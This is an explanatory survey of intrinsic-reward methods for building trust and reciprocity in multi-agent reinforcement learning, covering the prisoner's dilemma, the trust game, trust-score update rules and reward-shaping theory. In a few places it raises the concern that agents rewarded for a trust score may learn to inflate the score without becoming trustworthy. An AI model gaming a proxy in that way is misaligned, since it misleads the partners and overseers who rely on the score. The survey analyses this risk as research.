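# Intrinsic motivation for trust-building in multi-agent reinforcement learning

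## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate, and what an intrinsic reward adds

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each affects what the others experience. When every agent learns only to raise its own score, the group often settles into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. Some methods address this by giving each agent an extra reward for social behaviour, such as returning help, keeping a good reputation or being trusted. Researchers call this reward, which is computed inside the agent, intrinsic, and they call the approach "intrinsic motivation", a term from psychology.

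### Learning alone and learning together

An agent, in this field, is a program that observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number in return, the reward. Its policy is the rule that takes it from observations to actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Its return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

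The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. During training, the agent plays many times and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher returns.

When several agents learn together, each has its own reward and return, but what happens next depends on all their actions. The most direct way to train them is to let each agent learn separately and treat the others as part of the environment. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this independent learning and note its known weakness, which is that each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe treating other agents this way as a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent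 reasons about how the others learn.

An agent that maximises its own reward and treats other agents as part of the environment is called a naive learner. It can learn that its partner is currently generous, but its learning rule doesn't account for the fact that exploiting the partner now will teach the partner to stop being generous.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The smallest game that brings out the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect:

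| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, partner 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

The 5 is the temptation payoff, the 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, the 1 the punishment for mutual defection, and the 0 the "sucker's payoff". Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so it is the better move either way. Two players who reason this way both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. A game like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone.

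Repetition changes the calculation, because a player can now make its future behaviour depend on what the partner does today. Take the harshest version of such a threat, known as grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever. Against a grim-trigger partner, a player who always cooperates collects 3 every round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects takes 5 once and at best 1 in every round after that, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

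$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

At γ = 0.9, cooperating returns 30 and defecting returns 14. At γ = 0.3, the returns are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat of punishment fails to deter defection. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of course notes, works through the same algebra for slightly different payoffs. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the game continues for another round, in which case the threshold means that the players must have at least a 50% chance of meeting again.

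Grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection, which makes it a poor rule for agents that sometimes make mistakes. Tit-for-tat is a milder alternative that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It is the simplest form of reciprocity. Because it forgives, however, a player can defect once for 5, accept a single 0 as punishment and return to cooperation, whereas cooperating in both rounds would have earned 3 and 3. This defection gains nothing only when 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, so with these payoffs tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of at least about 0.67 to sustain cooperation.

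Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The entrants in the second had all seen the results of the first. Enthusiasm for the strategy has since cooled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it came only fourteenth of fifty in the anniversary tournament that copied Axelrod's set-up most closely, and any strategy's success depends heavily on which others are present.

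Cooperation can last once it exists if the discount factor is above the threshold. But permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any discount factor, because cooperating with a partner who defects in every round earns 0 instead of 1. Many more equilibria lie between these two extremes, with every possible share of cooperative rounds. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem, and it does not determine which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach.

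### Why naive learners reach the bad equilibrium

Self-interested learners usually reach mutual defection, even when they value future rewards highly. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The discount factor was 0.96, well above the 0.5 that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round, so it could represent tit-for-tat. Over 50 training runs, the naive pairs averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly mutual defection. They did no better in a version where they followed the exact gradient of their expected return, so noise does not explain the result. Pairs using a learning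 rule that accounts for the partner's next learning step averaged −1.06, which shows that agents could learn to cooperate in this game.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, made the starting conditions even more favorable to cooperation. Their agents began each game as if both had just cooperated, and the game had only a 5% chance of stopping after each round. They then varied how tempting defection was. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs had changed so much that the game was no longer a social dilemma. People in laboratory experiments, however, learn to cooperate under comparable conditions. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain the agents' failure by mutual defection's larger basin of attraction, meaning that small improvements lead to it from most starting policies.

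Early in training a partner behaves more or less at random, cooperating half the time whatever happened before. Under the payoffs above, cooperating with such a partner earns 1.5 per round on average and defecting earns 3. Because the partner doesn't retaliate, the learner drifts towards defection, and the partner does the same for the same reason. If the partner has already learned some reciprocity, and cooperates 70% of the time after cooperation and 30% of the time after defection, steady cooperation earns 2.1 per round and steady defection 2.2, so defection is still slightly better. A naive learner has a reason to cooperate only when its partner already reciprocates strongly, and the partner, also a naive learner, has no reason to start reciprocating.

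Agents need memory to stop defecting against each other, but memory alone is not enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent that cannot recall the last round cannot respond to a defection. Even with memory, though, always defecting remains an equilibrium.

### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is a single move labelled "cooperate", but most real cooperation consists of many small actions, none of which is cooperative on its own. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. They test empirically whether a game qualifies by pairing cooperative and defecting policies in every combination and checking whether the long-run payoffs form a social dilemma. Three such games recur throughout the literature.

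Coins, a game from Lerer and Peysakhovich, puts two players on a small grid where coins of two colours appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, so two players who grab everything average about zero. In their experiments, selfish training produced players that grabbed everything, and the scores formed a prisoner's dilemma. Two selfish players scored 2 each per game, while two players trained on the sum of both scores left each other's coins alone and scored 68 each. When a selfish player met a cooperative one, the selfish player scored 109 and the cooperative one scored −56.

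*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes two games for larger groups, Cleanup and Harvest, each with five players. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody leaves it to clear waste from a distant aquifer, but each player would rather stay with the apples and let the others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers, so restraint by one player mostly benefits the rest.

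Standard self-interested learners failed in both. Hughes and colleagues point to a difficulty that the prisoner's dilemma does not capture. The benefit of taking the last apple is immediate, but the harm comes many steps later and is spread over everyone. Learning algorithms are bad at connecting the two across so much unrelated experience. Making an agent patient with a high discount factor does not help if it never makes that connection.

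The same pattern appears in more recent software. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt these games to run fast on graphics chips and trained agents under different degrees of reward sharing. The table gives mean returns when agents learn from their own reward alone, when they value another's reward half as much as their own, and when all learn from one common reward. It includes Gift Refinement, where a token grows in value when its owner gives it away, so an agent benefits from giving only if others give back.

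| Game | Own reward only | Half-shared | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |

A common reward is the best of the three settings in three of these games, but not in Clean Up. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent can hardly tell which of its own actions helped, and an idle agent earns as much as a busy one. A more basic problem for building trust is that a common reward presupposes a designer who controls every agent, and it produces agents that cooperate unconditionally. The cooperative Coins player that lost 56 points was such an agent paired with a selfish one, and reciprocity would have protected it.

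### Adding a reward inside the agent

An intrinsic reward leaves the game as it is and changes what the agent learns from. The reward that comes from the environment is then the extrinsic reward, and the usual form is a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{extrinsic}} + w \times r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The weight *w* sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou et al., 2018) gives the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards separate weights. The two forms are equivalent as long as the extrinsic weight is above zero, because only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best.

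Intrinsic motivation was not originally a social idea. Developmental psychologists regard it as a main driver of early learning, in which small children explore out of curiosity, with no particular goal. Researchers borrowed it for tasks where rewards are rare. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent moving at random may never receive any reward, so a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places gives it something to learn from. Hao and colleagues find that such bonuses help a great deal when rewards are sparse or delayed, but can make performance worse in ordinary tasks, because the agent is optimising something other than the task. A curiosity bonus tends to shrink as the surroundings become familiar, but a bonus for reciprocity or reputation has no such built-in end, so any mismatch between the bonus and the behaviour it should encourage can persist throughout training.

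One of the methods that Guo and colleagues tested shows how easily a mismatch arises. Social Value Orientation expresses the division of rewards between an agent and the others as an angle, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance from a target angle. A target of 45° stands for equal shares. In the prisoner's dilemma, with angles in radians and a weight of 4, a defector who gets 5 against a cooperator incurs a penalty of about 3.1. That leaves 1.9, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, as a designer would want. But the cheated cooperator incurs the same penalty on top of its 0, and two defectors with 1 each incur none, because their shares are equal.

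The mixed experimental results fit this. In Coins, agents with the 45° target reached returns of 160, compared with 12 for agents with a purely selfish target. In the open version of Harvest, where agents that strip the orchard at the same pace are also equal, returns stayed at 68, compared with 80 for the selfish target.

Equality is fairly simple to measure. Trust, meaning a willingness to act in a way that leaves one worse off if the partner behaves badly, is harder to measure, and an agent rewarded for a trust score will learn whatever raises it. Researchers still need to establish which internal signals produce reciprocal behaviour among agents that would otherwise defect, and whether trust can be one of those signals without agents learning to raise the score while giving their partners no good reason to trust them.

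## What trust can mean to a learning agent and how it is computed

To reward an agent for trust, a designer first needs a number that represents it, and researchers disagree about what that number should measure. The sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988) defined trust as the probability one agent assigns to another doing a particular thing, when the first agent must act before it can check. This definition makes trust a belief. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, follows organisational research that defines trust as an intention to make oneself vulnerable because one expects well of the other party. That research goes back to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who named three things that make somebody seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use Lee and See's definition of trust as an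 attitude, in which a person expects a machine to help with her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose.

In all of these definitions, the one who trusts has something to lose. They differ over whether trust is the expectation or the readiness to act on it. A learning agent can compute an expectation from past observations, but its readiness to act shows only in what it does. It is clearest to use "trust" for the readiness to act and "trust score" for the number that a system computes in its place. An agent can have a high trust score for a partner and still refuse to rely on that partner if a betrayal would do enough harm.

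### The trust game

The standard laboratory test of trust is a game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe described in 1995. An investor receives, say, $10 and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to give back. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, each ends up with $15. If the investor sends nothing, it keeps its $10 and the trustee gets nothing. But a trustee that cares only about its own money keeps the whole $30, and an investor that foresees this sends nothing.

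Researchers usually treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, but an investor can also send money out of generosity or a taste for gambling. To account for generosity, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) also uses a version of the game in which the other player cannot return anything, so any money sent is a gift. Only what an investor sends beyond that amount can count as trust. *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022) checks for a taste for gambling. In hundreds of trust games between an OpenAI language model and a human experimenter, the model trusted more often when real incentives were at stake than when the choice was hypothetical. It consistently chose a certain option over an uncertain one when no other player was involved, so a liking for risk does not explain its trust.

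The game also shows the difference between trust and trustworthiness, which people often confuse. An investor that sends $10 to a trustee that keeps all $30 has trusted an untrustworthy partner. If the trustee would have returned half, but the investor knows nothing about it and sends nothing, the trustee is trustworthy but not trusted. The second case is a particular problem for learners, because an agent that never relies on a partner gets no evidence about how that partner would have behaved.

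Reciprocity differs from both trust and trustworthiness. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, defines it as giving up some of one's own payoff to reward or punish somebody for an earlier action. It is direct if the action affected the person who responds, and indirect if that person only observed it. A trustee that returns $15 out of gratitude reciprocates without trusting anyone, because it moves last and nobody can take advantage of it afterwards. A trustee that always hands over half of what it holds, whether the investor sent the money or it arrived by mistake, is trustworthy but does not reciprocate, because it is not responding to the investor's action. Reciprocity also includes returning harm for harm, which is not part of trustworthiness.

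Agents can cooperate without trust when a threat removes the risk. Kuipers calls this coerced cooperation, in which a credible punishment means that neither partner has to accept any vulnerability. Grim trigger sustains a similar kind of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who knows that its partner would lose by defecting needs to be confident that the partner can work this out, but doesn't need to believe in its goodwill. A high joint reward is therefore weak evidence that a group of agents has learned to trust.

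Finally, reputation is an assessment that others can see or share. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of people and robots, lets a person update her trust in a robot based on a teammate's reports. It assumes these reports are truthful. If they aren't, an agent that behaves badly can still have a good reputation. A trustworthy newcomer may also have no reputation yet.

### When trusting pays

Whether a self-interested investor should trust is a matter of expected value, and Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, work it out for the trust game. The investor starts with an amount T and sends a fraction r of it, which the experimenter multiplies by K. With probability p the trustee returns a fraction α of what it received, and otherwise it returns nothing. The investor can then expect to end up with

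$$T(1-r) + p\,\alpha K r T = T\,[\,1 + (\alpha p K - 1)\,r\,].$$

Sending money pays on average if αpK is greater than 1. If the experimenter triples the money and the trustee returns half, p has to be above two thirds. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* includes a version in which the investor simply chooses whether to trust. Both players get $10 if the investor does not trust and $15 if the trustee honours the trust, while a betrayal leaves the investor with $8 and the trustee with $22. Trusting pays on average if 15p + 8(1 − p) is greater than 10, which is true for any p above 2/7. The threshold is lower because a betrayal costs the investor only $2.

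Nobandegani and colleagues also consider trustees that respond better to larger transfers, so that both the share returned and the probability of returning it grow with r:

$$\alpha(r) = \alpha_0 r^m, \qquad p(r) = p_0 r^n$$

They prove that the best choice is still all or nothing, because the expected gain is a convex function of r and is therefore highest at one end of the range. The investor should send everything if α₀p₀K is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. With α₀ = 1, p₀ = 0.5, K = 3 and m = n = 1, sending all $10 gains $5 on average, but sending $5 loses about $3, because the trustee then returns half as large a share half as often. A cautious investor that tested this trustee with small sums would wrongly conclude that it should not trust the trustee.

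Ten simulated investors then learned over 20,000 rounds how much to send, choosing from eleven amounts ranging from nothing to everything. They used Thompson sampling. For each amount, an investor counts how often the trustee returned something and how often it returned nothing. Each round, it draws a plausible probability of a return from each pair of counts and sends the amount that looks best given those draws. The investors came to send nothing when α₀p₀K was 0.75 and everything when it was 1.5, whether the trustee's response was constant, linear or quadratic in the amount.

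So a self-interested learner needs no special reward to start trusting if its partner is trustworthy enough. But these simulations leave out the harder half of the problem, because the trustee follows a fixed rule instead of learning. The investor also knows in advance what share it will get back if it gets anything, so it only has to learn the probability of getting something back. If the trustee were a naive learner too, it would find that every dollar it returned lowered its payoff in that round. It would learn to keep everything, and the investor would then do best to send nothing.

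### Three ways to keep a trust score

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can summarise the partner's conduct in a score. The simplest method is an exponentially weighted average:

$$T_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,T_{\text{old}} + w\,e$$

Here e is 1 if the partner did what it was trusted to do and 0 if it did not, and w is the weight on new evidence. *Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for automated cars merging onto a highway among human drivers. Each car starts with a score of 0.5 for every neighbour and uses a weight of 0.6. The score therefore depends mostly on recent events, with the latest making up 60% of it and the one before that 24%.

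If a car's trust score for a neighbour is 0.4 or more, it considers cooperative manoeuvres such as yielding or opening a gap. Below 0.4, it drives defensively. The score, T, also determines how much the neighbours' rewards count in the car's own reward. Their share is (T − 0.4)/0.6, or zero below the threshold, so it is about 17% at a score of 0.5 and 95% at 0.97. Trusting its neighbours therefore makes a car's reward more social, but the car gets no reward for being trusted.

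The published results make it hard to tell whether the trust score helped. In the densest traffic, with every car automated, the collision rate was 2.5% for the full system and 5.2% for cars that followed fixed rules. But the full system also includes reinforcement learning and a game-theoretic module for lane changes. Pan and colleagues tested versions without some components to separate their effects, but the table of results contradicts the text. According to the text, the full system improved safety, travel time and comfort the most, but in the table it has the smallest reductions of the four versions on all three measures.

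Guo and Yang keep two running totals instead of one average. A success adds an amount w_s to the total α, a failure adds w_f to the total β, and the score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability:

$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With both totals starting at 1 and both gains equal to 1, the score is nearly the proportion of successes. Each new event matters less as the record grows. One failure after three successes lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.67, but one failure after thirty successes lowers it only from 0.97 to 0.94. This suits a partner whose reliability never changes, which Guo and Yang assume and list as a limitation. Agents in MARL are usually still learning, so a partner's behavior early in training is poor evidence of its current policy. A weighted average, which gradually discards old evidence, works better in that case.

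Guo and Yang designed their model to describe human trust. They fitted it to 39 participants who ran a simulated surveillance mission with four drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model did not fit the participants whose trust swung up and down, or the four who almost always reported very low trust.

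Once failures weigh more than successes, the score stops being an estimate of reliability. For a machine that succeeds a fraction q of the time, it settles in the long run at

$$\frac{q\,w_s}{q\,w_s + (1-q)\,w_f}.$$

With the gains of 20 and 50 that Guo and Yang use as an illustration, a drone that is right 80% of the time ends up with a score of 0.62. This score is too low as an estimate of what the drone can do, but it may predict well how a person will feel about the drone. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) uses the model in this second way, for robots that choose actions with a person's trust in mind.

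Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, build the same imbalance into a rule for firms that cooperate and compete at once. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, then put a version of it into a set of environments for MARL. The rule compares what a partner contributes with a baseline and turns the difference into a signal s between −1 and 1. Trust then changes by

$$+\,0.10\,s\,(1-T) \ \text{ if } s>0, \qquad -\,0.30\,|s|\,T \ \text{ if } s<0.$$

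Pant and Yu describe this as trust that falls three times as fast as it rises, in line with research on human relationships. The ratio of the two rates is three, but the changes in trust also depend on the current score, and they differ by a factor of three only at T = 0.5. At 0.9, a full violation lowers trust by 0.27 and a full act of cooperation raises it by 0.01. At 0.25 the two changes are equal, and below that trust rises faster than it falls. Changes in a plain average also depend on the current score, though less strongly, since a score of 0.75 has three times as much room to fall as to rise.

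The second layer is a longer memory, which Pant and Yu call reputation. In the 2025 model, each agent privately keeps a damage score R for each partner. A full violation raises R from 0 to 0.6, and R then fades by 3% per step. All gains in trust are multiplied by 1 − R. In Coopetition-Gym, the second layer is a smoothed record of trust. In the 2025 model, a violation also reduces trust by up to 50% more when the injured agent depends heavily on the partner.

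The table shows how the scores change when a partner honors the agent's trust three times, betrays it once, and then honors it again. All scores start at 0.5. For the last two rows, every signal is at full strength and neither agent depends on the other.

| Rule | Kept | Kept | Kept | Broken | Kept | Kept acts in a row needed to undo the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weight 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 3 |
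| Average, weight 0.6 (Trust-MARL) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Beta count from 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 4 |
| Up 0.10, down 0.30 (Coopetition-Gym) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 4 |
| The same with damage score (2025 model) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 9 |

After the same five acts, the scores range from 0.47 to 0.75. An agent that cooperates only above 0.6 would keep cooperating under the first three rules and stop under the other two, so a threshold that works with one rule may not work with another. The Trust-MARL cars, which use a threshold of 0.4, would turn defensive after the single break and become cooperative again one step later.

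The damage score, R, more than doubles recovery time. In Pant and Yu's formula, it slows the growth of trust but does not cap it, although they call it a ceiling. Trust keeps rising towards 1 as long as R is below 1, and in their simulations the median recovery after 35 periods of steady cooperation was 111%.

### Changing the reward in Coopetition-Gym

Five of the twenty environments in Coopetition-Gym centre on trust. TrustDilemma is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two agents each have 100 units per step and choose how much to contribute and how much to keep. The game ends early if trust collapses. In RecoveryRace, two agents start after a crisis and have 150 steps to restore trust to 90% of its maximum. The other three model a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, a negotiation in which breaking a commitment carries a fee, and a market with public reputation scores.

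Pant and Yu trained sixteen learning algorithms under three kinds of reward. The private reward is the agent's own payoff. The integrated reward adds a share of each partner's payoff, larger for partners the agent depends on more. The cooperative reward is the group's average payoff. The experiment therefore tests what happens when agents value their partners' payoffs, not what happens when they are rewarded for being trusted.

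Pant and Yu measure the effect as the percentage by which the return under the private reward is lower than the return under the integrated one. The median was 24.2% in the trust environments, the lowest of the four groups, and 59.7% in the collective action environments. They suggest that where trust changes over time, it already supports some of the cooperation that would otherwise depend on valuing the partner's payoff. That is plausible, because an agent in these environments has a selfish reason to keep its partner's trust.

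The percentages are hard to interpret, however, because the integrated return counts the partners' payoffs as well as the agent's own. Suppose two agents earn the same amount and each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.5. The integrated return is then 1.5 times the private one, and the measure is 33% even if neither agent has changed its behaviour. A median of 24.2% is therefore no evidence that the integrated reward made agents more cooperative.

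Two other results are more informative because this kind of double counting cannot produce them. For five combinations of algorithm and environment, all in the trust group, the integrated return was lower than the private one. The worst case was MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, in TrustDilemma. Adding a share of a partner's positive payoff should raise the total, so a lower total suggests that these agents played the game worse when their reward included that share.

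In the negotiation environment, by contrast, an algorithm called MASAC ended three of seven runs with returns between −14,736 and −6,223 under the private reward, but its returns were around 24,000 under the integrated reward. Giving weight to the partner's payoff seems to have kept the agents out of a mutually destructive outcome. This is one algorithm in one environment, but together with the TrustDilemma result it shows that the same change of reward can help or harm depending on the learner and the game.

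Under the integrated reward, the best algorithm that trained each agent separately did 7.7% better in the trust environments than the best one that used all agents' observations during training (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 13.1%). Pant and Yu argue that the agents' own actions keep changing the level of trust, so a central estimate of the group's performance never settles, but they did not test this explanation separately.

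### Who decides what counts as "kept"

All of these rules assume that someone can tell a kept promise from a broken one. Pan and colleagues count a neighbour's action as cooperative if it helps the judging car reach its goal, whatever the neighbour intended or promised. A driver who brakes to avoid an obstacle and blocks the merge therefore counts as uncooperative, while one who leaves a gap through inattention counts as cooperative.

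Guo and Yang's case is easier because the participant learns immediately whether a drone has identified a threat correctly. But a drone also has no incentive to cheat. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, their score covers ability but leaves out benevolence and integrity, which matter most in a social dilemma.

In Pant and Yu's model, the trust signal depends on how much a partner gives relative to the baseline, which the modeller takes from contracts, social norms or the partner's past behaviour. If the baseline comes from past behaviour, a partner that has always given little does not fall short by giving little again. The signal is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference between the partner's contribution and the baseline, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. It is very sensitive near the baseline: with the standard setting, it is already at −0.96 when a partner falls two units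 short. Under the published formula, an agent with 100 units that gives 48 when the baseline is 50 damages trust almost as much as one that gives nothing.

The standard for judging a partner can matter more than the formula for computing trust. Suppose an investor sends $10 in each of five rounds, and each time the trustee receives $30 and returns $12. The investor gains $2 per round, so if the standard is whether the partner helped, the trustee meets it every time, and a running average that gives each new round a weight of 0.2 rises from 0.5 to 0.84. A modeller who considers an even split fair would set the baseline at $15. The trustee then falls short in every round, and its score under the Coopetition-Gym rule drops from 0.5 to 0.08.

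## How an added reward changes a social dilemma

An agent with an intrinsic reward learns from its total reward, so it effectively plays a game with different payoffs from the original. For a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma, the new payoffs fit in a table, from which we can determine the stable outcomes before training any agents.

### Bonuses for cooperating

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 receive a bonus *b* whenever both of them cooperate. Your total reward is then:

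| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 + *b* | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the bonus *b* reaches 2, because defecting against a cooperator then gains nothing. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is, because a player whose partner defects still gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With a bonus above 2, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, a coordination problem in which each player does best to copy the other.

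A larger bonus makes the coordination problem easier. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns *p*(3 + *b*) on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{b-1}.$$

At *b* = 3 the partner has to cooperate more than half the time, and at *b* = 5 more than a quarter of the time. Since a partner early in training cooperates about half the time, a naive learner without memory drifts towards cooperation only if the bonus is above 3. In the repeated game a smaller bonus helps, because it lowers the discount factor that grim trigger needs from 0.5 to (2 − *b*)/4, which is 0.25 for a bonus of 1.

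Suppose instead that each player gets a bonus *c* for cooperating, whatever the partner does. If *c* is above 2, cooperating is better against both a cooperator (3 + *c* against 5) and a defector (*c* against 1). Cooperation is then a dominant strategy, and two learners with this bonus have no coordination problem. But if the partner has no such bonus and always defects, the agent keeps cooperating, because its total reward of *c* is more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Its extrinsic reward is then 0 in every round, and more training won't correct this because the agent is already maximising its total reward. A bonus between 1 and 2 reverses reciprocity, since the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect.

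The agent with the conditional bonus is safer because it learns to defect against a constant defector, which earns it 1. But no choice of numbers gives both this protection and a guarantee of cooperation in a single round. If each agent's best reply to a defector is to defect, mutual defection is an equilibrium.

Many methods use a share of the partner's reward instead of a fixed bonus. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep if cooperation is to be dominant. If each keeps a fraction *s* and receives 1 − *s* of the partner's reward, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5*s*, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when *s* is below 0.6. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5(1 − *s*), which is more than the 1 from mutual defection when *s* is below 0.8. Both conditions hold only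 when *s* is below 0.6, so each agent has to give up more than 40% of its reward.

Larger games have no such formula, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the threshold by training. Agents first learn policies using only their own reward, then continue training as the shared portion increases step by step. If these initially selfish agents end up cooperating, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable. In one seven-player game, the group's reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, an agent still weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as any other player's.

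### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Some added rewards do not change the game in this way. Authors often use "reward shaping" for any reward that a designer adds, but potential-based shaping is a narrower idea. The designer gives each state *s* of the game a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and when play moves from *s* to *s′* the agent receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole game, the discounted sum of these rewards telescopes:

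$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it again on departure. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and nothing the agent does can change that. (If the game ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.)

Suppose the state in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the result of the last round. The potential Φ is 10 after mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise, including at the start, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first round of mutual cooperation then gives a shaping reward of 9. Each further round of it gives −1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and a defection after mutual cooperation gives −10. If both agents always cooperate, each gains 9 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which also adds up to 9. An agent that instead defects in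 the second round gains 9 and then loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The discounted shaping rewards add up to zero in both cases. For the same reason, if the potential is a trust score, an agent gains no extra shaping reward by losing a partner's trust and winning it back.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best for an agent learning alone. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents. Shaping shifts an agent's return by the same constant for every policy it could follow, so its best replies to the others stay the same. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive shaping rewards.

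Lu, Schwartz and Givigi also proved a converse in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014). If an added reward depends only on the states before and after a move and is not potential-based, it may change the equilibria of some games, though not necessarily all.

Potential-based shaping does not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. In a repeated game that also has cooperative equilibria, shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach by changing what they try early on. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several common learning algorithms, a shaping reward has the same effect on learning as setting the agent's initial estimate of each state's value to that state's potential. Shaping thus gives the agent a first guess about which states are good, which it can revise with experience.

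Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents in a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one, where both agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky route and coordinate in 72% of runs. With potentials that favoured coordination, they did so in every run. With potentials that favoured a mismatch, they learned neither to coordinate nor to mismatch, and instead took the safe route, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. Devlin and Kudenko then rewarded the agents for entering certain states, including 30 for the mismatch, without deducting the reward when they left. This made a mismatch worth 20 in total, and the agents learned to mismatch even though that isn't an equilibrium of the original game.

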